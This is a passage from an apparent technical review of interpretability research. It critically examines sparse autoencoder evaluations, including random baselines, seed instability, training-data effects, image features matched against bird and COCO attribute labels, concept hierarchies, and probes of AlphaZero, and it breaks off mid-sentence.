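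Measures of how well an SAE rebuilds activations also do little to distinguish trained networks from random ones. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) reports explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.82 across the layers of the smallest Pythia model, and from 0.63 to 0.80 after the researchers randomised everything except the embeddings.

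Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many tokens each feature covers. They measured it with the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples. A feature that fires only on "circular" has an entropy of 0 bits, one split evenly between "round" and "circular" has 1 bit, and one spread evenly over eight words has 3. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In random models it stayed low, so their features mostly fired on one token or a few.

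A feature that fires on only one token groups a word only with itself, so it contains almost no information about what the network treats as similar. It still counts as a success in an average interpretability score. Entropy can't replace that score, because the control had high entropy at every layer, presumably from features that fired on unrelated tokens. A feature that fires on many different tokens and has a description that predicts them would be better evidence of a learned grouping.

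These results show that the metric is weak and that many features of random networks reflect the text. They don't establish that the features of trained networks reflect only the text, a conclusion Heap and colleagues explicitly reject. Their experiments cover only one family of models and one collection of text.

### How random weights preserve structure

One explanation for the high scores is that text is sparse to begin with, since any passage involves only a few of the many things people write about. Heap and colleagues use a small model to show why random weights would preserve this. Suppose an input x comes from a long list z of underlying features, nearly all of them zero:

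x = Dz + noise,

where each column of D is the direction of one feature. A layer that multiplies x by random weights W produces

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise.

The list z stays the same, and only the directions change. If there are three features and one is active at a time, the inputs lie along three lines. Multiplying by a random matrix moves the lines but almost never merges them, so dictionary learning can still find three directions after the layer. Heap and colleagues also passed such data through a small random network with a ReLU step, and the lines became, if anything, more distinct.

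Random networks may also create sparse structure. When Heap and colleagues fed pure noise into a random network, an SAE could describe the output almost as sparsely as when the input had sparse structure. Here the structure comes from the network's architecture, without training or data. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in language models. In the control, the inputs were noise and the descriptions hardly worked, which suggests that architecture alone isn't enough for a high interpretability score.

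### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network trained and randomised the SAE instead. They first tested SAEs on artificial activations, each a sum of about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200 in a 100-dimensional space. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all directions were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none (one found three), although they explained about 67% of the variance.

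In language, some features are far more common than others. When the artificial directions also varied in frequency, all four designs had an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from directions that are mostly wrong.

Nobody knows the right directions for real activations from Gemma 2 2B, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with restricted ones. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature fires, and its decoder holds the feature's direction. The researchers froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

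The comparison used four measures. The first two were explained variance and an interpretability score. The third was how well the single best feature identifies a property of a text, such as its language or topic, where guessing is right half the time. The fourth was causal editing, which swaps feature values between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

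| SAE | Explained variance | Accuracy of best feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The SAE whose decoder stayed near its initial values scored 0.88 on interpretability, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that random baselines match trained SAEs on all four measures, but their main comparison uses whichever restricted version did best on each measure. No single version comes close to the trained SAE on all four. Across 30 comparisons in two language models, fully trained SAEs did significantly better every time on explained variance, 21 times for the best feature, and 20 times on causal editing.

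The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds. If w is a decoder direction's starting point and f is any direction at right angles to it, both of unit length, then 0.8w + 0.6f stays within the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, nearly every direction is almost at right angles to w, so each feature can move a long way towards almost any useful direction. Tightening the limit to 0.95 leaves much less room to move, and the scores fell to 0.69 for explained variance, 0.64 for the best feature and 0.68 for causal editing. The last two are still fairly high, which supports the criticism of those measures better than the 0.8 results do.

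For interpretability, the encoder matters most, because descriptions predict when a feature fires. Both restricted-decoder versions trained their encoders freely. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives 0.5. The score therefore separates trained activation patterns from random ones, though 30% is high for untrained patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found interpretable patterns along random directions in BERT. Both networks were trained, so even a random direction can pick out inputs that the network learned to represent similarly.

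The test of the best feature is also weak, because the SAEs had 73,728 features and some will match a given property by luck. Causal editing may not separate good SAEs from bad ones either. At a later layer of the same model, every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

### Sparse autoencoders as topic models

An SAE might find themes in a collection of data even if none of its features is a mechanism inside the network. Girrbach and Akata (2026) formalize this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*. They start from latent Dirichlet allocation, a topic model in which each document has its own mixture of topics. To produce each word, the model draws a topic from the document's mixture and then a word from that topic.

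They then replace words with vectors. Each contribution to a document draws a topic k from the mixture, a direction close to that topic's own direction, and a random strength. The document's embedding D is the sum of all its contributions plus some noise. The derivation assumes that contributions are numerous and individually small, that all contributions from a topic point in exactly the same direction, and that the total strengths of different topics are independent. The embedding then simplifies to

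D = Wa + noise,

where the columns of W are the topic directions and aₖ, which is never negative, is the total strength of topic k in the document.

The remaining step is to find the most probable strengths for a given embedding. If the noise follows a bell curve with variance σ², small total strengths are exponentially more likely than large ones, and all mixtures of topics are equally likely, the most probable a is the one that minimises

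‖D − Wa‖²/(2σ²) + β Σaₖ,

where β sets how quickly large totals become unlikely. This is the SAE's training objective, a squared error plus an L1 penalty. A feature corresponds to a topic, and its activation to the amount of that topic in the document.

The derivation shows that an SAE can be read as a topic model, but not that it has to be. The same formula follows if each strength has its own exponential distribution, without any documents or topics. The derivation is also shaky in how it treats κ, a parameter that controls how closely a document's actual strengths follow its mixture. Girrbach and Akata assume κ is large when they simplify the embedding, but set it to 1 to obtain the L1 penalty.

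The reading works well for whole documents and images. On five text collections, Girrbach and Akata merged SAE features into 50 topics and asked a language model to find the word that didn't belong in a group of six. The model found it 54% of the time, compared with 45% for topics from the best rival method. They then applied one SAE to four image collections. Topics such as "Fluffy Animals" and "Delicate Plants" were more common in ImageNet than in the three collections from the web, and people were less common. The embedding model and the SAE were the same for all four, so these differences come from how people assembled the collections.

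If features are themes, then a list of features describes the data at least as much as it describes the network, and a theme that is rare in the data may get no feature at all. Girrbach and Akata also argue that researchers shouldn't expect steering with a single feature to work, since features explain an embedding only in combination. Their experiments don't test this on language model activations, where an SAE receives one token at a time. Those activations also have to determine the next word, which a document's theme only partly predicts.

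### A new seed and a different dictionary

SAE training starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed that sets these weights and kept the network, the text and its order the same. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one, separately for encoders and decoders, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity each time. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

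Paulo and Belrose found that two runs with different seeds shared 30% of their features for an SAE with 131,000 features trained on one component of Llama 3 8B, and 42% for a smaller SAE trained on a Pythia model. When they compared nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of a run's features had no match in any of the other eight. Some features therefore reappear in almost every run and others in almost none, since only about 1% would be missing from all eight if every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each run.

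Features without a partner can still have good descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The closest available feature in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. An analyst who had only the first SAE would probably accept the citation feature as a concept of the network, even though the second SAE lacks it. Such features were less common, though, and features shared by more runs had higher scores on average.

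Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. For every feature in one run, they calculated the share of other runs that contained a similar decoder direction. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the matching criterion is easier to meet, since it ignores the encoder and lets several features match the same feature in another run.

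Unstable features mostly responded to rare surface forms. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Given only a feature's description, GPT-5 predicted whether the feature was stable with an accuracy of 0.88. Rarity may explain some of the instability, because the SAE has few examples from which to learn a precise direction for a feature that seldom fires.

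### Two ways to divide a circle

An unstable feature may be part of a larger pattern that every run finds but divides differently. The months of the year are a useful example because researchers have found features for them arranged in a circle in several language models. Suppose the twelve months lie 30 degrees apart on a circle, and an SAE has three features for them but can use only one at a time.

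In one run, the three directions might point midway between February and March, between June and July, and between October and November. Each month activates the feature with the nearest direction, so the groups are January to April, May to August, and September to December. Another run might learn all three directions rotated by 60 degrees, which would make the groups March to June, July to October, and November to February.

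Both dictionaries explain about 72% of the variance, because in each group two months lie 15 degrees from the feature's direction and two lie 45 degrees from it. Training therefore does not favor either dictionary. Every direction in one run is at least 60 degrees from every direction in the other, a cosine similarity of at most 0.5, so none of the features would count as shared. An analyst could easily name both sets of groups, with labels such as "spring" or "winter months". Both runs find the same plane, but the random seed determines the boundaries between the groups, which is called basis ambiguity.

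Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. The data had 100 true directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 confined to one plane and the other 80 unrestricted. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Features for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, although the plane itself stayed largely the same.

The evidence from GPT-2 supports the same conclusion. The unstable features of one run occupied much the same part of the space as those of another. But that part covered 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, as measured by effective rank, compared with about 80% for stable features. Two regions that large would overlap a good deal anyway. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that basis ambiguity may not explain every unstable feature.

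### What the stable features do

Even if much of a dictionary depends on the seed, the features that are stable across seeds could still contain most of what the network uses. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by deleting features from the reconstructed activations and passing the result back to GPT-2. Because unstable features fire rarely, they deleted four of them for every stable one. Deleting the unstable features still barely affected GPT-2's predictions, while deleting the stable ones harmed them much more.

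Stability also distinguishes trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although descriptions of these features could still score highly, as in Heap and colleagues' experiments. The drop in stability is the best reply to those experiments because it shows that trained networks contain reproducible directions that the random network lacked.

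The collapse is slightly surprising, since the features of random networks mostly follow single tokens, and the tokens are the same in every run. One possible reason is that a dictionary of 16,384 features can't cover all of GPT-2's about 50,000 tokens, so each run may learn features for a different subset.

The design of the SAE affects stability too. With the original ReLU design, 81% of features were stable and 0.3% were unstable, with about as many features active at a time as in TopK. But it explained less of the variance (0.83, compared with 0.89 for TopK). More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after ten billion tokens. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, larger dictionaries overlapped less between seeds. So a researcher who wants more features or a closer reconstruction may end up with more features that depend on the seed.

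One remedy is to collect features from several runs, remove near-duplicates and use those that reappear most often to initialise a new SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues found that such an SAE was more stable than an ordinary one and explained about as much variance. But the method needs several training runs, and a stable feature may not match a human concept. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* points out that recurrence across runs doesn't validate a feature's meaning. Runs that use the same design and text can all reproduce the same artefact.

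### The text used to train the autoencoder

An SAE is trained on the activations a network produces on a collection of text, usually not the text the network itself was trained on. Kissane and colleagues argued in a 2024 post, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, that the choice of text matters, using the direction behind a chat model's refusals as their example. Interpreting SAEs as topic models implies the same, because themes missing from a collection can't become topics.

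In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared the features of SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens of text with those of an SAE trained on 500 million. Even with 5 million tokens, the SAEs reconstructed activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million. But for one design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features met Paulo and Belrose's criterion for being shared. This rose to 17% with 25 million tokens and 29% with 50 million. For the ReLU design, it rose from 28% to 47%.

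These numbers don't isolate the effect of the text. Ghosh and colleagues report that they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each activation only once. With a fixed batch size, these can't both be true, so the SAEs with less text may also have had less training. The runs also seem to have started from the same random weights. In two of the three matching pairs the paper describes, both features have the same position in their dictionaries, which would almost never happen by chance. Korznikov and colleagues found that decoder directions stay close to their starting points early in training. If the runs shared starting weights, some of the matches would come from those weights rather than from the text, and runs with different seeds would probably match less well.

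The choice of training activations mattered as well as their number. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with a method that repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. The second method favours unusual activations, and those it chose in Gemma were 19% to 29% larger than average. SAEs trained on its selections had higher interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons, but usually reconstructed activations less accurately. Choosing activations for variety can therefore make features look more interpretable while the SAE represents the network's ordinary activity less faithfully.

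The experiments on quantity and selection don't show what happens when the kind of text changes. To find out, researchers would need to train separate SAEs on, say, news and fiction, with several seeds for each, and check whether features differ more between the two kinds of text than between seeds.

### Features shared between models

If different language models learned the same features, those features would be less likely to be accidents of one network or one training run. Lan and colleagues tested a weaker claim, that features are arranged in similar ways even if they aren't identical. They paired each feature in one model with the feature in another whose activations on the same text correlated most strongly with its own, then compared the arrangement of the paired decoder directions in the two models.

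A measure of how well feature directions match after a linear transformation gave 0.70 for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.009 for shuffled feature pairs. RSA on the same features gave only 0.195, though shuffled pairs scored almost zero. The two models' features are therefore arranged in related ways, but the distances between individual features agree much less closely.

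Some groups of related features matched better than others. Between two Pythia models, 24 features for emotions scored 0.83 and 32 for countries scored 0.72, compared with about 0.15 for shuffled pairs. Between two generations of Gemma, the features for countries scored 0.39, which was not significantly better than shuffling.

Lan and colleagues typically kept only about 20% of the feature pairs in their comparisons. They removed features that fired mainly on punctuation or spaces, and pairs that shared no word among the tokens that activated them most. This filtering raised the scores considerably. Requiring a shared word also favours features that respond to particular words, which even random networks can produce. Shuffling the pairs controls for chance but not for this selection.

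Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. Lan and colleagues used that collection to compare Gemma 2 9B with its instruction-trained version, which is the same size, so some of the similarity they found may come from the shared seed. This is less of a problem when comparing the 2B and 9B models, whose activations have different lengths.

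Even a perfect match between models wouldn't show whether the shared features come from the text or from the task. The models in each pair learned the same task, predicting the next token, from text that probably overlapped a great deal. Training models on different kinds of text and comparing their features would help separate these two explanations.

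## Sparse image features checked against annotated attributes

Researchers who train SAEs on image networks can compare the features with labels that people have already given to photographs, so no language model has to describe the features or judge the descriptions. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* for CLIP, which was trained on images with captions, and DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. They used a collection of bird photographs with labels for 312 attributes, such as a striped breast, and COCO, which has everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. For each combination of network and image collection, they trained four SAE designs with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features.

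### Matching features to attributes

Klotz and colleagues ignore how strongly a feature fires and record only whether it fires on a photograph. Its precision P for an attribute is the share of the photographs it fires on that have the attribute. Its recall R is the share of the photographs with the attribute that it fires on. The F₁ score combines the two:

F₁ = 2PR/(P + R).

One-to-one matching pairs each attribute with the feature that has the highest F₁. This works badly if the SAE has divided one concept among several features, which researchers call feature splitting. Klotz and colleagues therefore also match attributes to combinations of features joined by a logical OR, so that a combination is active if at least one of its features fires. Their procedure picks the feature that fits the attribute best, sets aside the photographs that feature covers, and picks the feature that best fits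 the remaining ones. It stops when the combination's F₁ no longer improves, or after three features. To pick each feature, they recommend a variant called F₀.₅, which gives more weight to precision:

F₀.₅ = 1.25PR/(0.25P + R).

Suppose the birds in photographs 1 to 4 of ten have striped bellies, and a dictionary contains four relevant features.

| Feature | Fires on photographs | P | R | F₁ | F₀.₅ |
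|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes anywhere | 1–7 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Visible belly | 1–4, 8, 9 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Striped sparrow | 1, 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Striped warbler | 3–5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

With F₁, the procedure picks the belly feature, which already covers all four photographs, and stops at an F₁ of 0.80. With F₀.₅, it starts with the sparrow feature, adds the warbler feature and reaches an F₁ of 0.89.

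Klotz and colleagues illustrate splitting with a striped belly represented by one feature for stripes and another for bellies, but OR doesn't suit that case. Combining the two features with OR selects photographs 1 to 9, which gives an F₁ of only 0.62. Requiring both to fire (AND) would select exactly the right four photographs. The paper's formula for the overall score contains an AND, but the algorithm uses OR. An SAE that represents a striped belly much as people describe it, as stripes on a belly, can therefore score lower than one with a separate feature for each kind of striped bird.

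Combinations consistently matched the labels better than single features. When the procedure could use up to 20 features per bird attribute, half the attributes needed five or fewer. But all the SAEs scored well below linear classifiers that Klotz and colleagues trained on the same activations with the human labels. The networks therefore contain more information about the attributes than the SAE features recover.

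To account for chance matches, Klotz and colleagues also matched features from an SAE with random weights to the annotated attributes. The random SAE's score rose steadily with dictionary size, so they subtracted it from the score of a trained SAE of the same size. In one design on COCO, combinations of up to ten features scored 0.34 above this baseline with a dictionary of 256 features and 0.40 above it with a dictionary of 2,048.

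Like the random baselines for language models, this comparison exposed weak metrics. The Monosemanticity Score, which measures how similar a feature's activating images are to one another, hardly distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. However, every comparison used trained image networks. Repeating the comparisons with an untrained network or raw pixels would show which matches depend on what CLIP and DINOv2 learned, since a feature may match a label such as "brown upperparts" by detecting little more than colour.

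### Changing one attribute

A feature can match an attribute because it responds to something that usually appears with that attribute. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in one respect. The bird pairs show the same bird in the same pose and setting, but with one attribute changed, such as a striped belly instead of a plain one. The COCO pairs show the same scene with and without one kind of object.

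For each pair, they check whether the features matched to the added attribute switch on and those matched to the removed attribute switch off. Switching on counts as 1, switching off as −1 and no change as 0. With Δ_add and Δ_rem as the averages over all pairs, the score, called TAPAScore, is

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem.

Suppose that in ten pairs the "striped" features switch on five times and off once, while the "plain" features switch off three times. Then Δ_add is 0.4, Δ_rem is −0.3 and the score is 0.7. The maximum score is 2 for the birds and 1 for COCO, where the edits only remove things. Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero on both collections.

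The test depends on the edits changing nothing else, which is hard to guarantee. A classifier flagged 54% of the 3,063 bird pairs as doubtful. Members of the research team reviewed the flagged pairs and removed 130, about 8%. But in a later blind check, they rejected 20.7% of 150 flagged pairs and 10.7% of 150 unflagged ones. People can evidently disagree about whether two pictures differ in exactly one attribute, even when that is the only question. For COCO, the team kept 2,534 of the 9,000 pairs generated and reviewed every pair it kept.

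Klotz and colleagues also checked the features matched to attributes that an edit was supposed to leave alone. These features changed state 21% of the time for birds and 12% for everyday scenes, which the researchers consider low. But if the bird figure covers all 312 attributes, editing one attribute also switched the features for about 65 others. Some of these attributes probably share features, since "yellow head" and "yellow throat" could both rely on a feature for yellow.

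### Why a larger dictionary can match better and respond worse

On bird photographs encoded with CLIP, the TopK design's matching score rose until the dictionary had 2,048 features, but its TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. In two other designs, the two scores rose and fell together. On COCO, the matching score rose with dictionary size in every design and levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 features. Beyond that size, TAPAScore fell in three of the four designs. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

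One COCO feature shows how F₁ and TAPAScore can diverge. In a dictionary of 2,048 features, the best match for "sports ball" fired most strongly on four tennis photographs, one of which contained no visible ball. Suppose 100 photographs in a collection contain a ball, and a tennis feature fires on 60 photographs, 50 of them with a ball. Its F₁ for "sports ball" is a respectable 0.63. But if an editor removes the ball, the court, player and racket remain, so the feature probably stays on and adds nothing to TAPAScore.

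A larger dictionary has room for more features of this kind, and the matching procedure will choose them if they fit the labels. Subtracting the score of an untrained SAE corrects for chance matches but doesn't remove these features, because tennis and balls do occur together in the photographs. So better matching with a weaker response to edits suggests that some matches reflect correlations in the data. People may still recognise the matched feature, but it represents tennis rather than the ball.

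Correlations are even stronger among the birds, because a bird's species largely determines its attributes. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained to recognise attributes in the same photographs. Some of these networks could use only a small patch of the photograph to predict each attribute. When every bird of a species had the same training labels, these networks often relied on the head to predict attributes of the body, wings and tail. If networks trained directly on the attributes take this shortcut, an SAE trained without labels could easily produce features that respond to species but match those attributes.

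Correlation may not explain the whole decline, because editing also changes how a network responds to a photograph. A classifier trained on the original bird attributes scored 0.58 on original photographs and 0.42 on edited ones, and narrow features may be especially sensitive to such changes. The decline was also milder for DINOv2 on the same photographs and labels, so the correlations in the photographs must interact with what each network learned. A test could avoid using a generator by comparing real photographs of balls away from tennis courts with photographs of empty courts.

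### Who labelled the birds

Klotz and colleagues use annotated attributes as a substitute for human judgement because they reflect what "human observers consistently identify as meaningful". The way the bird labels were made gives less support for "consistently". *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) took its attributes from an online tool for identifying birds. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then answered 28 questions about each of 11,788 photographs, such as which of fifteen colours the belly was. The workers were therefore applying distinctions already set by a tool designed to tell species apart. A feature that matches these attributes could reflect a human concept or only a distinction that is useful for classifying birds.

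Wah and colleagues warned that attribute labels are more prone to error and "user subjectivity" than species names. They mention releasing annotations from several workers per image, but specify five workers only for the positions of body parts. According to *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), each attribute label came from a single worker who was not a bird expert, and one worker might call a belly red and another rufous, a reddish brown. With only one answer per attribute for each photograph, nobody can calculate how often two workers would agree.

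The nearest available figure comes from Saralajew and colleagues, who compared each photograph's labels with the majority labels for its species. The two sets of labels agreed on about 82% of the image–attribute pairs, and on about 84% when the worker labelling the photograph was certain. Some disagreements are errors, such as labels for the body and tail in a photograph that showed only a bird's head. Others reflect real differences between males and females, or body parts that are out of view.

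Much of an 82% agreement could also arise by chance, because most attributes are absent from most photographs. An average photograph has about 32 of the 312 attributes, so two people who each ticked 32 at random would agree on about 82% of the 312. Saralajew and colleagues used a shorter list of 112 more common attributes, for which chance agreement would be lower, but they don't report a figure corrected for chance.

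*Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) collected new labels in which annotators could express uncertainty about an attribute. The annotators varied in how well calibrated they were, and were probably overconfident. They also gave substantial probability to attributes missing from the shorter attribute list.

These problems affect the SAE scores in both directions. Klotz and colleagues show a combination of features matched to "orange upperparts". The four photographs that activate it most strongly all show orange birds, but three lack the label because the orange is on the underside. The combination responds to a colour that people would recognise, but not to the more specific attribute on the list. In another case, the features activated on striped breasts that a worker had failed to label.

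Colours are also difficult because they have no natural boundaries. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's activations for colours lie on a smooth curved surface. SAEs tend to divide such continuous ranges unevenly, splitting some parts more finely than necessary and covering others with several redundant features. If image networks represent colours in a similar way, there is little reason to expect the SAE's boundary between red and rufous to match the worker's.

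### Names from a list of words

In *Discover-then-Name* (2024), Rao, Mahajan and colleagues had earlier tried to name image features without attribute labels. CLIP represents images and words in the same space, so they compared each SAE feature's direction with CLIP's embeddings of the 20,000 most common English words and chose the closest word as its name. They then asked people whether the names fitted.

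The survey covered 15 of the SAE's 8,192 features and, for comparison, nine individual neurons from CLIP. Each question showed twelve photographs that strongly activated the feature or neuron, and its proposed name. The 22 respondents, recruited internally, rated from 1 to 5 whether the photographs shared a concept and whether the name described it. They rated the SAE features as more coherent and generally better named than the neurons. Features whose directions were far from any word scored worse, and some had no recognisable concept.

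Seeing the name may have raised the coherence ratings, and Rao and colleagues didn't include plausible wrong names to measure this effect. We can also infer little about the other features from such a small sample, although it included five from the group with the weakest match to any word.

The names also depend on the list of candidate names. Two features were both named "bridge", but when the researchers added more specific terms, one became "arch bridge" and the other "suspension bridge". When they instead removed "bridge" from the list, they got names such as "prague" and "lisbon". The features stayed the same, so changing the vocabulary alone can affect whether two features seem to represent the same concept, and whether a feature seems to represent a structure or a city.

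A smaller test used a collection of scenes with 102 human-labelled attributes. Rao and colleagues divided the number of attributes shared by the predicted and human lists by the number that appeared on at least one list. The named SAE features scored 18.3%, and CLIP scored 22.0% when it compared each photograph directly with the attribute names. Discovering features first and naming them afterwards therefore recovered the human labels slightly less well than starting with the attribute names.

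### From general to specific

People often arrange categories in levels, so that every sparrow is also a bird. An SAE could represent this with a bird feature that fires on all birds and a sparrow feature that fires only on sparrows. But training encourages feature absorption, in which a specific feature also encodes the general category and the general feature stops firing where the specific one fires.

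To see why, suppose a network represents a sparrow as b + s, where b is a direction for birds and s is a direction for what distinguishes sparrows. Both directions have length 1, and they are at right angles. An SAE can reconstruct this with two features, each with an activation of 1, for a total L1 penalty of 2. It can also use one feature along b + s with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is lower, so training favours the single feature. The "bird" feature then fires on gulls and robins but not on sparrows, even though anyone who knows what a sparrow is would call it a bird.

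*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven requirements for a good hierarchy. The first three concern meaning. Each feature should be understandable, a child such as "tennis racket" should be more specific than its parent "tennis", and the children of one parent should resemble one another.

The other four requirements concern activations. When "tennis racket" fires, "tennis" should fire too, and usually at least as strongly. When "tennis" fires, at least one of its children should often fire. The parent's activation should also increase with the activations of its children. These requirements apply on average, since someone may be sure that an object is a racket but unsure whether it is for tennis or squash.

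They trained six SAE designs on activations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4, a Google model that handles images and text. Most designs don't produce an explicit hierarchy, so they built one by linking two features as parent and child if the parent was active in at least 90% of the cases where the child was active. This rule largely guarantees that an active child has an active parent, so meeting that requirement is not a separate finding.

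For CLIP, an ordinary TopK SAE had about 2,100 of its 6,144 features in the hierarchy, nearly all on two levels. The children were mostly more specific than their parents and similar to one another, but parents seldom fired together with any of their children. Another design was trained to reconstruct each image with its 64 strongest features, then with 128, and so on up to the whole dictionary. It had about 3,300 features in the hierarchy and was much better at producing several levels, with more than 1,100 features on the third level or deeper.

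Imposing a hierarchy in advance didn't help. One design fixed 361 parent features with 16 children each. Parents and children fired together as intended, but many of the children had no recognisable meaning, and the children of a feature for kitchens and living rooms had no clear connection to it.

Absorption was a problem in all the designs. Each had many groups in which the parent feature's activation fell as its children's rose, even when both were active, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. An analyst who ranks photographs by a general feature such as "bird" could therefore find the clearest examples of particular birds near the bottom. Sparsity creates the pressure towards absorption, so this is at least partly an artefact of the method and doesn't show that the network itself fails to treat sparrows as birds.

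No people judged whether the features were coherent. Grandien and colleagues used the Monosemanticity Score, the measure that hardly distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones in Klotz and colleagues' tests. For a feature with rescaled activation aᵢ on image i, it is

Σ aᵢaⱼ sim(eᵢ, eⱼ) / Σ aᵢaⱼ,

where eᵢ is a network's embedding of the image, sim is cosine similarity and the sums run over pairs of images. A feature that fires on images with similar embeddings gets a high score and counts as specific, while one that fires on varied images counts as general. The network's notion of similarity therefore takes the place of a person's, as in ACE. If the embeddings come from the network under study, as they seem to, the score can't reveal where that network departs from people.

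Grandien and colleagues checked the measure against ImageNet's class hierarchy, which people designed. In 94% of parent–child pairs, the child class scored as more specific. The result is reassuring, but the test is not very demanding. A class such as "dog" contains all the images of its breeds, so it is nearly always more varied than any one of them. They acknowledge that the measures don't fully capture whether a hierarchy makes sense to people.

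Some of the groups found in CLIP would make sense only to some people. One feature for birds had angels among its children, probably because of the wings. A feature for chickens had hens and roosters below it but also eggs, which are associated with chickens but aren't a kind of chicken. Another feature covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, which look very different but can all be called "pool" in English, and CLIP learned from captions. A network trained on French captions would probably be less likely to group swimming pools with billiards, because French uses separate words for them, *piscine* and *billard*.

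## Concepts from AlphaZero and other game-playing agents

Networks that learn from photographs, captions or text can pick up human distinctions from the people who produced the data, but a program that learns a game only by playing against itself has only the rules and the results to learn from. If its internal groups still match human ones, the game itself must be the reason.

### When two situations are the same for an agent

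An agent is a program that repeatedly observes a situation, called a state, and chooses an action. A task-relevant abstraction can group states where the same action is best, or states with the same value, which is the total reward the agent can expect from then on. In the strictest version, bisimulation, two states are bisimilar if each action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar.

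Suppose a robot stands in a corridor of five squares with an exit in the middle. It can move left or right, it earns 1 for reaching the exit, and each extra step reduces the reward by a tenth. The best move is right from squares 1 and 2 and left from squares 4 and 5, so grouping squares by best action puts 1 with 2 and 4 with 5. Grouping them by value puts 2 with 4, which are both worth 1, and 1 with 5, which are both worth 0.9. Bisimulation keeps all four apart, because moving right from square 2 reaches the exit, while moving right from square 4 leads away from it.

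Suppose a second corridor has the same layout but red walls instead of blue. Each red square is bisimilar to the blue square in the same place, even though they look different. Neighbouring blue squares look almost the same but aren't bisimilar. Grouping by appearance would therefore separate the squares by colour, which makes no difference to the robot.

In chess, two different positions are hardly ever strictly bisimilar, since they usually allow different moves. Researchers therefore look for looser similarities, such as whether two positions call for the same kind of plan, and someone has to decide which plans count as the same kind.

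### Human concepts in a self-taught network

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. For any position, its neural network computes an expected result and a probability for each possible move. Monte Carlo tree search uses these numbers to explore promising lines of play before the program moves.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used linear probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. Each probe is a simple formula trained to predict a labelled concept from the activations at one layer. They wrote code for 116 concepts, such as whether a player still has both bishops, and took others from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. The human concepts they tested were therefore those that chess programmers had turned into formulas. They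 trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games.

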